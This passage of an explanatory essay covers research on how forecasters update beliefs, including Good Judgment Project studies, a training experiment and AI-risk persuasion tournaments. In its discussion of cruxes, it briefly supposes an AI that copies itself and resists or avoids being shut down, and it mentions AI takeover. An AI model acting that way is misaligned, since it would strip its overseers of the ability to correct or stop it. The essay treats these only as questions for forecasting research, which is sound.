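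Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts by more than 3,000 Good Judgment Project forecasters on nearly 300 events and found 20% more movement than Bayes' rule allows. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test and found a large excess of movement among people who made large changes and almost none among those who made small ones.

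People can change their forecasts too much and still underreact, because the two methods measure different things. In the simulation, making every change 30% smaller makes the net change from the first forecast to the last 30% smaller, except when forecasts reach 0% or 100%. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, while the Augenblick–Rabin test adds them all up.

A forecaster might start at 50% on a question where a single piece of real news should move the estimate to either 80% or 20%, but move only half as far, to 65% or 35%. By the time the answer is known, their average movement is 0.205, less than the 0.25 that the formula requires, so the test detects underreaction. If the same forecaster also drifts up ten points and back five times before the news arrives, for no good reason, those detours add 0.10 and bring the total to 0.305, which is 22% above the required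 figure. The test then finds excess movement, even though the forecaster still responds to real news only half as much as they should.

Most tournament forecasters did not enter enough forecasts for that many detours. Overconfident first forecasts probably explain more of the excess movement. If someone gives 10% to events that happen 30% of the time and never updates, the final jumps to 0% or 100% produce an average movement of 0.25, compared with the 0.09 expected from the initial uncertainty. That person fails the test without having reacted to any news. This explanation fits Atanasov and colleagues' finding that infrequent updaters had more excess movement than frequent ones.

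Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in experiments and in market prices, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A forecaster with this tendency would change a forecast too much after minor headlines and too little after important events.

### Changes that need no news

Ben, the forecaster in the earlier scoring example, could cut his estimate simply because time was passing. The right size for such cuts can be calculated. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 90 days and is equally likely to strike on any day it hasn't yet happened. If nothing has happened, the probability with d days left is

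1 − 0.8^(d/90)

The probability is about 11% halfway through and about 2% with ten days left. A conscientious forecaster would lower the estimate by about a fifth of a percentage point per day, so the records would show small, frequent changes.

This is consistent with the rule, discussed with the experts' bets, that the changes a person expects must average zero. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains that the possible changes can be lopsided and still average zero. In the example, there is an 89% chance that the forecast will have fallen to 11% by day 45 and an 11% chance that the event will have happened, sending it to 100%. The average is about 20%. Lewis adds that the same happens without a deadline. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to be mildly good for the candidate more often than not,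 and should allow for a larger drop if it is bad.

A run of changes in one direction is therefore weak evidence of either stubbornness or confirmation bias. Lewis suggests checking instead whether people's later forecasts are more underconfident than their first ones, which would indicate that they updated too slowly.

In the study by Atanasov and colleagues, the passage of time was relevant to 92% of the questions, and for 73% of all questions time was relevant and the status quo held. On that 73%, small changes to forecasts were clearly associated with accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.087. On the rest, the coefficient was 0.028, too small to distinguish from chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of those questions to be included, so the link may exist there too. But some of the advantage of small, frequent updaters probably came from remembering to adjust their forecasts as time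 passed, which is a real forecasting skill but has little to do with facing evidence against one's views.

### The training experiment

The project's experiment provides stronger evidence about cause and effect because it assigned training at random. Before each season, about half of the new forecasters were assigned to a course of about an hour. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and update for trends and the passage of time. Mellers and colleagues report that the course also warned them about wishful thinking, hindsight bias, belief persistence and confirmation bias.

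Trained forecasters were about 8–10% more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four seasons. In the sample that Atanasov and colleagues analyzed, they also made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts and updated about 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could have been chance. The training took only an hour of reading, and the improvement lasted most of a year. But the course combined so many lessons that the experiment cannot show whether the warning about confirmation bias had any effect.

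Atanasov and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that smaller updates accounted for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 55%. They concluded that training improved accuracy partly by making people update in smaller steps.

The experiment does not establish the second half of that conclusion, because it randomly assigned training but not the size of people's forecast changes. If the lesson about past frequencies gave people better first forecasts, those forecasts would have earned better scores and needed less correction later. Smaller changes would then accompany the improvement without causing any of it. The evidence on first forecasts supports this explanation, and so does the simulation, in which smaller changes alone made people less accurate.

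A reduction in random error could also have produced both effects. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarizes a 2021 paper in which Tetlock and others found that training slightly reduced noise in forecasts. The analysis also included only people who had updated on at least ten questions, and training may have affected who qualified. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to make smaller or larger changes and compare their scores.

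### Who took part, and on what questions

All of this evidence comes from volunteers who knew that the project was scoring and ranking them. In the two-year sample, 83% were men and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate education. They could skip any question. Professionals who have to forecast on assigned topics and please a boss or an audience may update their beliefs quite differently.

The questions also mostly concerned events that develop gradually, with hints arriving along the way. Atanasov and colleagues note that their results may not apply where information comes in large jumps, as in clinical trials, and where the best forecaster might make one very large change to a forecast.

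The records also don't show how people looked for evidence, which is where confirmation bias often begins. Some forecasters took precautions. The superforecaster Doug Lorch built a database of hundreds of news sources, labeled by ideology, subject and region, and wrote a program to make his reading as varied as possible, according to another passage that Slate Star Codex copied from the book. Nobody knows how many others did anything similar, or whether the people who updated most often read only what they agreed with.

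Few of the questions touched on anything the forecasters cared about politically, which is the most serious limit for the study of confirmation bias. IARPA chose the questions, most were about countries other than the United States, and about three-quarters of the forecasters in the two-year sample were American. Unlike many of the experts Tetlock interviewed about the Soviet Union, a volunteer who lowers the odds of a change of leader in Zimbabwe usually has no public position to defend.

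## Whether tournaments and structured debates bring opponents closer

Around the start of Donald Trump's first term, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes tested whether forecasting American politics makes people's political views more moderate. Their study appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2019. According to Harford's *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018), they recruited people for a tournament lasting many months, then randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group. One question was whether Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the US would withdraw from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

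By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group, and they saw the other side as less extreme. Neither Harford nor Good Judgment, which summarizes the study on its website, gives a figure for the difference. Harford suggests that forecasting works partly by exposing ignorance. People who try to explain how a law or a flush toilet works usually find that they can't, and in earlier experiments this made their politics more moderate.

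The researchers assigned people at random, but Good Judgment describes the forecasters as participants who "actively engaged" over two years. If the researchers left out people who lost interest, the groups may no longer have been comparable, because dogmatic people may have quit sooner. Moderating an opinion is also different from responding to evidence, since someone whose strong opinion is right gets further from the truth by moving to the middle.

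A student thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, tested how other people's opinions affect forecasts. Participants made forecasts, read those of a team with either similar or diverse views, and could then revise their own. The type of team made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read similar views revised more often. Confirmation bias could explain this, although people also have less indication of which way to revise when a team's members disagree with each other.

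### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock works with, ran a much larger test called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. In four stages of discussion, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half specialists, forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Such rewards are harder to apply to the longest-range questions, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize.

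*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) puts the median estimated chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

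Critics thought the discussion had been too shallow. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before and had too little time to absorb them. One participant said that discussion within teams had declined, and another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

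The institute responded in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views carry out together to find what would settle their dispute. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes it. The 11 skeptics among the study's 22 participants were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a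 year for at least a million years.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics questioned outside experts and read essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views. In a final survey, each side's account of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written. The concerned group knew, for example, that skeptics thought killing literally everyone would be very hard. Misunderstanding therefore probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, though some participants complained of it.

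The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, but the debate may have caused little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, which had grown quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think an AI takeover without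 an existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

Several participants changed their minds during the project, but mostly because of the news. There was no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so the only evidence of why they changed their minds is their own explanations.

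### What would change their minds

The main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly about events that might happen by 2030, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. A good crux concerns an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would have a large effect on the estimate.

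Participants gave the probability of each event and their estimate of the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it did not happen, since the three numbers have to be consistent with the person's overall estimate:

risk without the event = (r − p × q) / (1 − p)

Here r is the overall risk, p is the probability of the event, and q is the risk if the event happens. Suppose someone estimates the overall risk at 20%, gives some warning event a 15% chance of happening by 2030, and would raise their estimate to 40% if it happened. To be consistent with the formula, they should lower their estimate to (0.20 − 0.15 × 0.40) / 0.85, or about 16.5%, if 2030 arrives without the event.

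Like the reputational bets in Tetlock's expert interviews, these numbers make it harder to excuse a failed prediction. If the event hasn't happened by 2030, the person can't justify keeping the estimate at 20% by saying the event is merely late, because the 16.5% already allows for that possibility. They could still argue, perhaps correctly, that another development had raised the risk. The researchers asked about each event separately, so the answers don't show what participants would think if several happened together.

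The wording of a question also leaves some room for excuses. A person who expects AI to be harmless may assume that an AI that "resists being shut down" will do so only in some technical sense. If one does resist, that person can dismiss the case as harmless. But their estimate should already have averaged over harmless and alarming cases, so they would need to show that this one was harmless.

Resolving an ideal crux would nearly end a dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it does not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so by 2030 they should almost agree about the risk.

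The collaboration found nothing close to this. One of its best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, about ten times higher than before. But averaged over both possible answers, weighted by their likelihood, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Faster American economic growth, a popular topic in debates about AI, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

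Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. These peers were superforecasters for the skeptics and, for the concerned group, respected researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something important had happened, though they may simply defer to their peers.

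### Bias or reasonable disagreement

The case for bias rests partly on how little the skeptics changed their estimates. Suppose a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% comes to think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the right estimate is 25%. Weighting the two estimates accordingly gives about 1.3%. The median skeptic finished at 0.12%, which corresponds to giving the other side's 25% a weight of less than one in a thousand. That is very little weight for opponents whom the organizers had chosen carefully and whose arguments the skeptics could summarize well.

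Both groups also had reasons to resist changing their minds. An AI safety researcher who decides the danger is tiny has to question their career, while a superforecaster may be reluctant to abandon habits of thought that have worked well. If people also give an argument more weight when it comes from their own side, a debate with opponents will rarely persuade them. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible explanation.

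One explanation that doesn't involve bias is that the participants had little new to learn from one another. The skeptics had spent four months in the 2022 tournament, so their starting estimates may already have included whatever weight they thought the other side's arguments deserved. Hearing those arguments again should not change an estimate that already takes them into account.

Reasonable people who start far apart may stay far apart even when they get new evidence. Suppose an event is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If the event happens, Bayes' rule implies that someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%, and someone who put it at 25% should raise it to about 77%. Both have reacted correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76.

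The groups also disagreed about when the danger would come. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. A person who expects the danger centuries from now can't learn much about it from events before 2030.

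The two groups based these dates on different comparisons. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both comparisons are defensible, and there is no record of past encounters with superhuman AI to show which fits better.

The final estimates don't show which explanation is right, because a biased skeptic and a reasonable one could both end at 0.12%. But the innocent explanation better accounts for the near agreement about the next thousand years. A test like Tetlock's earlier one for double standards, using equally strong evidence for and against each participant's view, would be more informative.

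### When the first answers came in

By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. One of those results was an AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

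On climate technology, both groups had expected too much progress, and the specialists had been further off. Assuming that the world changes slowly would have improved forecasts about climate technology but worsened those about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

The AI results show that the forecasts were too low, but not that anyone failed to revise them. Participants stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. A superforecaster who gave the gold medal a 2% chance that autumn might have said 50% two years later, but these scores would not include the later forecast. To tell whether someone failed to revise, researchers need a second forecast from the same person after new evidence arrives.

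In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that he had been unsure whether a recent acceleration would last and had misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

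Todd made that forecast for a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. They predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank by about half without any organized debate. The panel was different from the 2022 tournament's, and the question was not about extinction. The averages also don't show whether people moved far enough, since nobody knows the right answer for either date.

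Conditional forecasts can provide a standard for judging later changes in belief. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 2% if AI progress through 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, an expert who gave those two figures and still says 2% in 2030 will have to explain what else has made AI safer.
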